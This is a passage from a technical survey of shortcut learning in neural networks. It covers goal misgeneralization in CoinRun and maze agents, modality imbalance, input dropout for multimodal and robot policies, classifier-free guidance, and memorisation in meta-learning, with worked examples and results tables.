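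Examples that contradict the lamp keep some of the error signal alive. Suppose the lamp is wrong in a share ε of the examples, and the policy has so far learned to follow only the lamp, with a well-calibrated confidence of 1 − ε. The error signal is then ε on each matching example and 1 − ε on each mismatched one. Both kinds of example push the instruction's weight in the right direction, with an average strength of

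(1 − ε) × ε + ε × (1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε).

At the start of training the strength was 0.5.

| Share of examples that contradict the lamp | Push on the instruction's weight, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 75% |

This policy would eventually learn to follow the instruction if there were any exceptions, but with 1% exceptions it would learn about 25 times more slowly than at the start. A real training run may end before the policy learns to do so.

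### Cues that are reliable early in training

If learning one cue early can keep a network from learning another later, it might help to make the shortcut unreliable at the start of training. Park and colleagues tested this by varying how often the texture matched the object in the first stage of training. In the second stage, they trained the same networks on images where texture was a highly reliable cue. For images where the object and texture conflicted, the table gives the percentage of choices that matched the object, then the percentage that matched the texture.

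| Texture matched the object early in training | After the first stage | After one pass through the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 82.7 |
| 25% | 24.3 / 29.0 | 1.7 / 94.1 |
| 50% | 15.4 / 55.8 | 0.6 / 98.1 |
| 75% | 8.8 / 74.7 | 0.2 / 99.4 |

Even a texture that was right only a quarter of the time influenced the networks about as much as the object did. Training first with an uninformative texture helped, but one pass through the second stage removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network classified by texture every time. The shortcut therefore has to stay unreliable in later training too. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images was no substitute for an unreliable texture, because the texture still predicted the label.

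Starting with random textures had a larger effect in a simpler task with four shapes and four textures. A small convolutional network with ordinary training got 5.6% of the images whose shape and texture conflicted right, while one that started with random textures got 81.2%. The shapes were probably easier to learn than the objects in CIFAR-10.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained simple classifiers on fixed image features instead of training whole networks. Most of these features came from networks that had already learned to recognise objects. With a texture that matched 75% of the time, the classifiers chose the object in 44.9% of the conflicting images and the texture in 29.3%. The texture was as predictive as before, but the object was much easier to extract.

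### How many examples must contradict the shortcut?

The best-known experiments on this question use CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

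In other tests, Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the agent's network had learned different shortcuts from the same data. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

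An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way, which collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only 3.63 percentage points better than a simple baseline, and the paper suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. A raw success rate in this game is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is looking for the coin.

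Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, by about two thirds on one reading of the plotted rates, and randomising it in more levels helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

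Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a cue until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller shares of contradicting levels, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games.

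| Game | Intended goal | Shortcut | Share of contradicting levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

No single dose works everywhere. One possible reason the two cheese games differ is that the agent has to locate the dish in each maze, as it does the cheese, while the corner is always in the same place. The corner may therefore be a more available cue.

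Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that pursuing the wrong goal can be almost optimal when it rarely conflicts with the intended one in training. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the shortcut loses nothing in levels where the shortcut and the intended goal agree, and at most 1 in levels where they conflict. If a share α of the training levels contain a conflict, the policy's average loss is at most α. Training that stops within α of the best possible reward can therefore stop at this policy. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, but it also occurred in their experiments.

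One remedy is to find the rare exceptions and train on them more often. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy gets in a level and the highest reward possible there. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used methods that keep the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The most flexible method, when given the exact highest possible reward, worked at every nonzero percentage of exceptions tested in all three games.

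The same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when its estimates of regret were less accurate. It works by giving more weight to levels that contradict the wrong input, so when the training distribution contained none, it could succeed only if its random edits to existing levels could create some.

### Missing shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Training examples that lack a shortcut but don't contradict it may not stop a network from relying on it. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 30% of the training images, they added a three-pixel line in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The remaining 70% had no line, so the network had to learn something about the objects to classify them. Yet accuracy was low on test images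 that had the wrong class's line.

Nothing in the training data discouraged this. Whenever the line was present, it indicated the right answer, so a network could avoid all errors by using the line where there was one and the object everywhere else. The network needed the object to get the whole dataset right, but not for the images with a line.

Dagaev and colleagues reduced the problem by first training a very small network, which could learn little besides simple cues. They then trained the large network with less weight on the images that the small one had classified confidently and correctly. The large network did better on images with misleading lines but was slightly less accurate on ordinary test images. The method assumes that simple cues are probably shortcuts, so it would also reduce the weight of examples whose intended signal is easy to learn.

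Real contradictions can also fail to make a network rely on the intended input, because a large network may memorise them. Suppose the lamp in the lamp example is wrong in 100 of 10,000 training scenes. Real camera images all differ slightly, for example in shadows and noise, so a large network can store the correct actions for those 100 scenes and follow the lamp in the rest. It then makes no training errors, just like a network that follows the instruction, but on new scenes it follows the lamp.

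Conditional mutual information shows the same problem. In the distribution the scenes came from, the instruction adds 0.08 bits of information about the correct action when the lamp is right 99% of the time. But if no two training scenes are identical, each scene is enough to identify its own correct action. H(Y|S) is therefore zero in the finite training set, and the instruction adds nothing. A model can then fit the examples without using the instruction, even though the underlying task requires it.

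Comparing the model's loss on the exceptions it trained on with its loss on new ones can show whether it learned the intended rule or memorised the exceptions. Both losses should be low if it learned the rule, but only the loss on the old exceptions will be low if it memorised them. Repeating the same 100 exceptions more often may just help the model memorise them, whereas new exceptions with different backgrounds and objects make memorisation harder.

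None of these experiments isolates memorisation, but one result from Dagaev and colleagues is suggestive. They used a network's confidence on each training image to predict whether the image contained a shortcut. Their accuracy was 91.5% with the small network but 70.0% with the large one, which is the same as calling every image normal. Presumably the large network had fitted nearly all of its training images so well that its confidence no longer depended on how it had learned them.

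Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the failures that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, because their standard training method generated new levels for every update. A weak error signal is more plausible. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, so even a 2% share of exceptions meant about 2,000 different levels. A percentage can therefore be misleading without the size of the dataset.

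### Faster and slower modalities

Networks that combine several modalities, or kinds of input such as text, images and sound, have a similar problem. They usually process each modality with a separate encoder and combine the results in a final classifier. When trained on all the modalities together, these networks tend to learn to use one well and underuse another. This is called modality imbalance.

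In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on several modalities often did no better than the best network trained on one of them, because a network learns from and overfits to each modality at a different rate. A single training schedule may be too long for one modality and too short for another. Their method, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own loss and weights that loss according to how much the network overfits to the modality compared with how much it generalises.

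In 2022, Peng and colleagues showed that the better-performing modality can dominate training and suppress the weaker one. The mechanism resembles the one in the lamp example. If the final classifier adds up the modalities' contributions, every encoder's update contains the same error term. Once the model gets most answers right using the stronger modality, that term shrinks and the weaker encoder learns little. Peng and colleagues' method, OGM-GE, slows the stronger modality's encoder so that the weaker one has more time to learn.

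*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2021 proof that, under mild assumptions, a model with several modalities is better than one with a single modality. In 2022, Huang and colleagues proved that, for a particular statistical model of the data, joint training learns only a subset of the modalities. Both results can hold because the first concerns what a model could achieve with more inputs, while the second concerns what training finds.

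Many balancing methods followed, and *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 of them on seven datasets. Some change the loss or the gradients, and others change how the network combines its inputs, in some cases by randomly dropping the stronger modality's features. The percentage accuracies on four of the datasets show how much the benefit varies.

| Dataset | Each modality alone | Joint training | Best balancing method |
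|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions of actors) | audio 59.4, video 58.1 | 65.5 | 80.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | audio 55.1, video 45.3 | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| FOOD-101 (dishes) | text 86.2, image 65.7 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | text 80.6, audio 71.1, video 71.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 |

Choosing the best of so many methods after seeing the results somewhat overstates the benefit of balancing, but the gap between the datasets is large. On CREMA-D, video alone is almost as accurate as audio alone. But both encoders were less accurate when trained jointly than when trained separately, and the video encoder lost more. Joint training had not fully extracted the useful information in the video, and the best balancing method added 14.5 percentage points.

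On CMU-MOSEI, joint training on text, audio and video did slightly worse than training on text alone. The best balancing method beat text alone by only 0.6 points. Audio and video may have contained little useful information that the text lacked.

### When balance is the wrong target

Making a model rely equally on each modality does not always make it more accurate. Xu and colleagues measured how much each modality contributed to accuracy by removing modalities from the trained model. They averaged each modality's contribution over the different orders in which the modalities could be added, which gives its Shapley value, and defined imbalance as the difference between these averages. In their examples from CREMA-D, reducing a large imbalance raised accuracy at first, but reducing it as far as possible lowered accuracy again, in some cases below that of ordinary joint training. They explain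 that when one modality carries more information than another, a model that uses them equally wastes some of that information.

Vo and colleagues tried to measure how well each encoder had learned, separately from how much the combined classifier used it. During training, they attached a probe to each encoder, which is a simple linear classifier that learns to predict the label from the encoder's output. The probe's errors do not change the encoder. The utilization gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst probes. Their method multiplies the weaker encoder's gradients by a factor of up to two, depending on how far its probe lags behind.

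At the end of ordinary joint training, the utilization gap on CREMA-D was 0.268, meaning that the better probe's accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher than the other's. This was the largest gap among the seven classification datasets measured. On AVE, another audio-visual dataset, the gap was only 0.017. The CREMA-D figure comes from batches of training data, which the encoders had already seen. With separate probes, trained after the networks had finished training, the CREMA-D gap was about 12.5 points.

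On its own, boosting the weaker encoder raised accuracy on CREMA-D only from 61.6% to 62.7%. OGM-GE, which slows the stronger encoder, reached 69.1%, and the two together reached 71.5%. With 15 training runs instead of five, the estimated benefit of adding the boost to OGM-GE fell from 2.3 to 1.6 percentage points but remained distinguishable from zero. The weaker encoder also improved, with its probe accuracy rising by 9.4 points, while the stronger encoder's fell by 0.8.

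The combined method did much less for the weaker modalities in two sentiment datasets where text alone is nearly sufficient. It raised accuracy from 72.4% to 72.6% on CMU-MOSI and from 70.4% to 72.4% on CH-SIMS, where OGM-GE alone did at least as well. The weaker encoders barely changed on either dataset. This fits the idea that rebalancing cannot extract information that is not there, but the choice of optimiser may also explain the result. Vo and colleagues trained the sentiment models with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the gradients by a constant has little effect. The boost might therefore have failed even if the weaker modalities had been informative.

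A low probe accuracy can mean that an encoder has learned too little or that its input contains too little information. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these causes and would also amplify a modality that was pure noise. Training the weaker modality alone helps to distinguish them. If it does much better alone than its encoder does after joint training, as with video in CREMA-D, the encoder is probably undertrained. If it does badly even alone, a larger gradient is unlikely to help. If it does well alone but adds nothing to the other modality, the two are redundant, like the instruction and the lamp when they always match.

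Better encoders do not guarantee that the combined model uses them. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that balancing methods address undertrained encoders but do not correct a finished model's dependence on one modality. The paper measures that dependence by dropping each modality in turn and recording how much the model's output changes. This is close to the definition of reliance, whereas the utilization gap measures only what a probe can read from an encoder.

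When inputs are redundant, rebalancing their learning rates can change which one the model relies on, but the data do not determine how much to rebalance. In the version of the lamp example where the lamp always matches, slowing learning on the lamp's weight by a factor of 100 makes the two cues contribute equally, so the policy chooses at random when they conflict. Slowing the lamp further makes the policy follow the instruction, and slowing the instruction instead makes it follow the lamp. All of these policies fit the training data, so the designer has to know which cue is intended to set the learning rates. A few training examples in which the lamp is wrong would supply that information.

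## Does removing inputs during training shift reliance to the others?

Examples that contradict a shortcut can take a lot of work to collect. Removing inputs from existing examples is easier. If a lamp always matches the instruction in a robot's training data, hiding the lamp in some examples leaves the instruction as the only guide to the correct action. This method, called input dropout, randomly removes a whole input channel from some training examples. Researchers call it modality dropout when the channel is a modality. Ordinary dropout instead switches off individual units inside a network.

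### The algorithm and its loss

Input dropout changes the training data as follows:

1. For each example, replace the chosen channel with a placeholder with probability p.
2. Keep the correct output the same whether or not the channel is missing.
3. Compute the loss and update the model as usual.

When people use the finished model, it normally gets every input again. With p now standing for the dropout rate, the expected training loss is

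(1 − p) × (loss with all inputs) + p × (loss with one input removed).

The placeholder can be a mask token, zeros or a learned "null" vector (*Do More Modalities Always Help?*, 2026).

One early version was ModDrop, a 2016 method for gesture recognition that *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) cites as prior work. Another, word dropout, came from text autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a short code. A decoder then rebuilds the sentence word by word from the code and the preceding words. Because the preceding words often suggest the next one, the decoder can ignore the code. Word dropout hides some of them during training so that the decoder needs the code.

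### Which input to remove

Removing the shortcut channel trains a model to manage with the intended channel. Removing the intended channel trains it to do without that channel. Let C be the intended channel, S the shortcut channel and Y the correct output. If S is missing from a share p of the examples, the best model that uses C beats the best model without it by

(1 − p) × I(Y;C|S) + p × I(Y;C)

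bits, where I(Y;C) is the information that C gives about Y on its own. When the two channels are redundant, the first term is zero, and the second makes C necessary. If C is missing instead, its value is only (1 − p) × I(Y;C|S), so a redundant channel stays redundant.

In the lamp example, the instruction and the lamp each carry one bit about the correct action and always agree.

| Input missing from 20% of examples | Bits the instruction adds | Bits the lamp adds |
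|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.2 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lamp in half of these, instruction in the other half | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Dropping inputs at random therefore makes both channels necessary, including the one that the designer wants the model to ignore.

### When the model can tell that an input is missing

Even if dropout makes the intended input necessary, the model may use it only when the shortcut is missing. For example, a policy trained with the lamp hidden in 20% of examples may still follow the lamp in a crossed test, where the lamp contradicts the instruction.

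| Policy | Training errors | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 0% | right |
| Follows the lamp and guesses when it is hidden | 10% | wrong |
| Follows the lamp, but follows the instruction when the lamp is hidden | 0% | wrong |

The last policy has learned a fallback. It fits the training data perfectly, and dropout does not push it to change because the lamp is always right when visible. The coloured-line experiment by Dagaev and colleagues, in which most training images had no line, shows that networks can behave this way.

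Some models cannot learn to use the instruction only as a fallback when the lamp is hidden. The simple two-weight policy from the previous section uses the same instruction weight whether or not the lamp is visible, and hiding the lamp only removes the lamp's term. Examples without the lamp keep increasing the instruction weight until the instruction outweighs the lamp when the two conflict. But with the lamp hidden in 20% of examples, this happens only after the policy gives the instructed action a probability above 99.9% when the lamp is hidden. A network with hidden layers can treat a missing lamp as a separate case, and a mask token makes this especially easy.

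The usual claim that removing inputs during training prevents a network from ignoring weaker modalities is too strong. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), which diagnoses truck engines from text, sensor data and fault codes, makes this claim for removing each input with probability 0.2. But all three inputs are present in about half of the training batches (0.8³ = 51%), and in those batches the network can still rely on the text alone.

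Replacing the shortcut with a plausible wrong value avoids the problem. If a coin toss sets the lamp in 20% of examples, the lamp is still right 90% of the time, but the lamp alone doesn't show when it is wrong. The instruction then adds h(0.9) = 0.47 bits, more than twice as much as when the lamp is hidden. Only a policy that always follows the instruction makes no errors.

### A robot's sense of its own position

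Most of the evidence from robots concerns a different shortcut. Many policies receive camera images and a reading of the robot's own position, such as its joint angles or gripper location. The reading helps with precise movements, but if the objects are in similar places in every demonstration, a policy can learn which movement usually follows each position and make little use of the images.

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only policy on an assembly task, but for ten time steps they replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received the position reading. The replacement made little difference while the robot continued a movement, but it reduced success when the robot had to change its movement and locate the next target.

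The most direct remedy is to remove the position reading in both training and use. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The results table shows the number of successes out of 30 trials.

| Position reading | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
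| Used as recorded | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Shifted to correct for the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Correcting the reading eliminated the failures, so the policy's reliance on it must have caused them. Adding noise also helped, presumably because noise makes the reading unreliable without marking it as missing. Collecting more varied data helped much less, as demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm raised success at the two new heights to only 11.7%.

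Averaged over the real-robot tasks, removing the position reading raised success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects or robot arms were moved sideways. This worked only because the policy predicted the gripper's movement relative to its current position. Policies that predicted absolute positions or joint angles failed every trial with a changed height or layout, even without the position reading. The cameras also had to show everything the task required.

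*SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested intermediate dropout rates by fine-tuning a vision-language-action model with the whole position reading removed from a random share of the examples. The demonstrations covered 50 tasks for two-armed robots from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, all in standard "clean" scenes.

| Examples without the position reading | Success in clean scenes | Success in randomised scenes | Average |
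|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 41.3% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 50.9% | 56.7% |

Every dropout rate did better than no dropout. At a 25% rate, the gain was larger in randomised scenes than in clean ones, as we would expect if the policy had started using the images more.

The size of the effect is less certain. 50% dropout did worse than both 25% and 75%, which is hard to explain, so chance differences between training runs probably account for part of the pattern. The policy trained without dropout scored 38.1%, well below the 58.3% that Li and colleagues list for π0.5, the model they started from. All five policies also came from a checkpoint already trained with this dropout, so even the 0% policy had been trained on examples without a position reading.

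*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a compact robot policy trained largely from scratch. The researchers normally dropped the position reading from 10% of examples. Training without this dropout lowered success from 79.5% to 78.6% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, objects and instructions. It made no significant difference on ordinary LIBERO or in either kind of RoboTwin scene.

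These figures come from one training run per version, with 10,030 test episodes on LIBERO-Plus, 2,000 on LIBERO and 5,000 in each RoboTwin setting. The 95% interval for the drop on LIBERO-Plus is 0.2 to 1.7 points, but it reflects only variation between test episodes. Three runs of the full method with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on LIBERO-Plus, so a difference of about one point between two single runs is weak evidence.

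In an earlier comparison with a simpler version of the policy, the same dropout improved success on RoboTwin by about four points. The final version was also trained on altered images, which may already have reduced its dependence on the position reading.

### Slowing an input instead of removing it

Lu and colleagues keep the position reading in every example but reduce how much the policy learns from it when the robot is likely to be changing its movement, which is when it most needs to look for its next target. Their method, GAP, divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement and trains a small network to estimate ρ, the probability of such a change. It then multiplies each update to the position encoder by λ × (1 − ρ), where λ is an adjustable constant, so the encoder learns less as ρ rises.

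They compared GAP with random dropout of the position reading on eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds for each method.

| Training method | Average success over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Cameras and position | 62.8% |
| Cameras only | 72.6% |
| Cameras and position, with position dropout | 73.3% |
| Cameras and position, with GAP | 80.7% |

Dropout roughly made up for the harm done by adding the position reading, but it still did worse than the camera-only policy on five of the eight tasks. GAP did better than the camera-only policy on all eight, so the reading contained useful information that the policy could use once the reading stopped interfering with learning from the images. Dropout did better than GAP on one task, pushing an object past a wall (79.2% against 73.6%).

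GAP also helped when objects started in places the demonstrations had not covered. In one such test, picking objects from a bin, the success rate was 32% with cameras and position, 59% with cameras only, and 67% with GAP.

### Targeting the dominant input

Shikada and colleagues wanted a robot to keep working when its cameras briefly failed. Their policy receives images, a written instruction and the robot's motor currents, which indicate contact and force. At each training step, they measured how much of the network's attention went to each input. They then dropped the input that received the most, at a rate that rose to 60% and returned to zero before training ended. They also added a loss term that rewarded evenly spread attention.

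In five trials on each of six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the policy trained with targeted dropout succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, about the same as a policy trained normally (14). A policy trained with random dropout succeeded in only 4. When the cameras failed at random for 10% of the robot's planning steps, the normally trained policy dropped to 2 successes, while the targeted dropout policy still had 15. Random dropout was not tested under camera failure because it had already done so badly.

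The attention measurements suggest that dropout's effect on which inputs a model relies on can be temporary. With targeted dropout, the images' share of attention fell to 0.19 while dropout was active, then rose to 0.37 once it stopped. With random dropout, the images' share was 0.95 at the end of training when the policy had images, even though it had trained on many examples without them.

Targeting the dropout may not explain the difference, because the policy with random dropout lacked the extra loss term. Before dropout began, that term alone had already brought the attention shares to 0.29 for the instruction, 0.37 for images and 0.34 for motor currents, and the final shares were the same. Attention is also only a rough guide to reliance, since it shows where a network gets information but not how much its output would change without that information.

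The dominant input may be the intended one. The targeted policy never closed a zipper, because it failed to grasp the tab in all five trials, while the policy with ordinary training succeeded three times. Reduced reliance on vision may have made precise grasping harder, although Shikada and colleagues caution that their data do not establish this.

An experiment by Clémente and colleagues shows more clearly that it matters which input is dropped. Their policy had two camera views, one from the robot's wrist. It succeeded in 11.4% of LIBERO-Plus episodes with a changed camera viewpoint when training could drop only the wrist view, and in 43.8% when training could drop either view. The first policy was never trained without the other view, so it probably relied on that view too heavily. Allowing either view to be dropped also nearly doubled the number of missing views, from 0.10 to 0.19 per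 example, which may explain some of the gain.

### Dropping video can increase dependence on sound

Speech recognisers that use both sound and video of the speaker's lips usually rely mainly on the sound. Developers often remove video frames during training so that the system can cope with missing video. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this using Mandarin conversations recorded in living rooms with a television on. The table gives the percentage of characters each system got wrong.

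| Training | Test with complete video | Test without video |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and complete video | 21.14 | 26.65 |
| Video frames missing from half of the examples | 21.72 | 25.64 |
| Video frames missing from every example | 23.26 | 25.91 |

Dropout made the systems perform better without video but worse with it. As the dropout rate increased, the systems made less use of video even when it was complete, and their transcripts and internal activations became more like those of the sound-only system.

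A similar trade-off appears in emotion recognition. In *AffectVerse* (2026), with a dropout rate of 30%, missing inputs lowered performance by 0.66 points instead of 5.12, but performance with complete inputs fell by 1.95 points. A rate of 15% removed 63% of the 5.12-point loss and lowered performance with complete inputs by only 0.57 points.

Dai and colleagues avoided most of this drawback. They first trained a "teacher" on complete video, then trained a second model on incomplete video while penalising it when its internal activations differed from the teacher's. The second model's error rates were 21.11% with complete video and 25.45% without. The penalty trained it to keep using the video, which dropout alone had not done.

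### Dropping the prompt on purpose

Developers of image generators deliberately drop the intended input from some training examples. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise, guided by a condition such as a class label or a written prompt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) replaces the condition with a null token in a random share of examples, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without the condition.

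When generating an image, they run the network both ways at each step and combine the results:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with the condition) − w × (prediction without it).

The difference between the two predictions is the effect of the condition, and a positive w amplifies it. Suppose one value in the prediction is 0.5 with the condition and 0.2 without it. At w = 0, the result is the conditional prediction, 0.5. At w = 2, it is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1, which triples the condition's effect from 0.3 to 0.9. A larger w makes the images match the condition more closely but also makes them less varied.

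The method is still in use, though some papers number the scale differently. In *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026), a scale of 0 removes the condition's influence, 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and higher values amplify that influence.

Dropout here trains the network to make the unconditional prediction. The subtraction during generation, rather than dropout itself, makes the output follow the condition more closely. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) supports this, since it matches the performance of standard guidance without dropping the condition in training. Guidance can also only amplify reliance that already exists. If a network ignores its prompt, its predictions with and without the prompt are identical, so guidance has no effect at any value of w.

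### What dropout can and cannot force

Dropout can force a model to use the intended channel alone, but only if that channel is informative on its own. In the formula for redundant channels, the benefit of dropping the shortcut is p × I(Y;C), which is zero when the intended channel C is useful only in combination with another input. For example, "Pick up the bottle" specifies a robot's task, but the robot cannot find the bottle without an image. Hiding all the images would teach it little about following instructions.

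Dropout cannot teach the model which channel to follow when both are present and disagree. Training on examples where the channels conflict can, and so can replacing the shortcut with realistic wrong values. If the task needs nothing from the shortcut channel, the designer can also remove it when the model is in use. The policy that follows the instruction only when the lamp is hidden would then always follow it.

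Removing an input doesn't work when it contains both the cue and information the model needs. For example, a robot that opens a cabinet whenever it sees one gets the cue from the same image it needs to find the handle. Removing the image would remove both, so what has to change in the training data is what the image shows or which instruction goes with it.

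## What makes a model learn from demonstrations instead of memorised answers?

In few-shot learning, a model receives a few solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, and then a query to answer in the same way. The designer wants the model to work out the task from the demonstrations. But if the model can get the training answers right from the query alone, it may ignore the demonstrations, memorise the answers, and then fail on a task it has never seen.

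### How a model can memorise every task

In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. In each training episode, it sees demonstrations of one task and has to answer that task's queries. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this goes wrong. The model sees a picture of an object and has to give the object's angle relative to that object's own standard position. The picture does not show the standard position, so the model needs a few pictures of the same object with their correct angles.

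However, the same 50 objects recur throughout training. A network can memorise each one's standard position, recognise the object in the query, and give the right angle without using the demonstrations. It will also do well on new pictures of those 50 objects and fail only on a new object, whose standard position it could not have memorised.

Yin and colleagues call this complete memorization and define it as

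I(Ŷ;D|X,θ) = 0,

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, D the demonstrations, X the query and θ the model's weights. The formula resembles the test for a necessary channel, but it uses the model's prediction instead of the correct answer, so it describes the model rather than the data. Memorization does harm when the demonstrations tell much more about the correct answer than the model's predictions reflect. This is the case for new objects, though not for the 50 familiar ones.

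Two common methods, MAML and the conditional neural process (CNP), often memorised answers when tested. MAML adjusts a network's weights with a few steps of training on the demonstrations. A CNP keeps the weights fixed and compresses the demonstrations into a summary, which the network uses along with the query. The pose models that memorised had a lower training error than those that used the demonstrations, so choosing the model with the lowest training error would have selected one that memorised. A better check for MAML is its accuracy on the training tasks before it adapts to the demonstrations. If that is already high, the network has memorised the answers.

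### Shuffling the labels

In classification, researchers usually prevent memorisation by reassigning the labels in every episode. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) illustrates this with dogs and cats.

| Episode | Demonstrations | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog = 0, cat = 1 | a dog | 0 |
| 2 | dog = 1, cat = 0 | a dog | 1 |

These two tasks are mutually exclusive, meaning no fixed mapping from queries to answers solves both. If each version is equally common, a model that ignores the demonstrations is right half the time, and the demonstrations add one bit. With five classes in random order, they add log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

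To measure the effect, Rajendran and colleagues removed the shuffling from standard benchmarks. They divided the classes into fixed groups, each with fixed labels, and then restored the randomness in two steps. The results table gives accuracy on new classes with one demonstration per class. Each Mini-ImageNet task has five classes of photographs. In D'Claw, the model must judge whether an object in a robot's claw has the right orientation.

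| Training tasks | Mini-ImageNet, MAML | Mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks | D'Claw, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, fixed labels | 30.2% | 32.5% | 72.5% |
| Fixed groups, shuffled labels | 42.7% | 32.5% | 79.8% |
| New groups, shuffled labels | 46.0% | 37.2% | 83.1% |

For MAML, most of the gain came from shuffling the labels, and the greater variety of groups added a little more. Shuffling made no difference to prototypical networks, which choose the class whose demonstrations are most similar to the query. Their architecture cannot tie a picture directly to a label number, so they need the demonstrations even without shuffling.

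Fixed labels make memorization possible but not certain. On five-class tasks from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, MAML with early stopping reached 98.1% accuracy with fixed groups and labels and 98.7% with full shuffling.

### When shuffling would destroy the task

Yin and colleagues also consider a system that suggests medicines from a patient's symptoms and past responses to treatment, where the patient's history serves as the demonstrations. Shuffling the medicines would make the history necessary, but it would also erase the real connection between symptoms and treatments that the system should learn.

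For such cases they limit how much the network can memorise. Each weight that could store answers becomes a bell curve with a learned centre and width, from which the network draws a value. The training loss then has two parts:

loss = error on the queries + β × KL(learned curves ‖ standard bell curve).

Storing 50 standard positions requires precise weights, which moves the learned curves away from the standard one and raises the KL term. The weights that process the demonstrations are not penalised, so the network incurs a smaller penalty if it gets the same information from the demonstrations. The network still memorises if β is too small, and it cannot store what it needs for the task if β is too large.

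| Test on new tasks | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Object pose, MAML (squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Object pose, CNP (squared error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes with fixed labels (accuracy) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes with fixed labels (accuracy) | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The Omniglot score without the penalty is close to the 5% expected from guessing. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, lowered the CNP's pose error only to 6.86. Part of MAML's gain on poses is due to a weak baseline, though. Rajendran and colleagues found that the original MAML model already used weight decay, and that removing it lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74.

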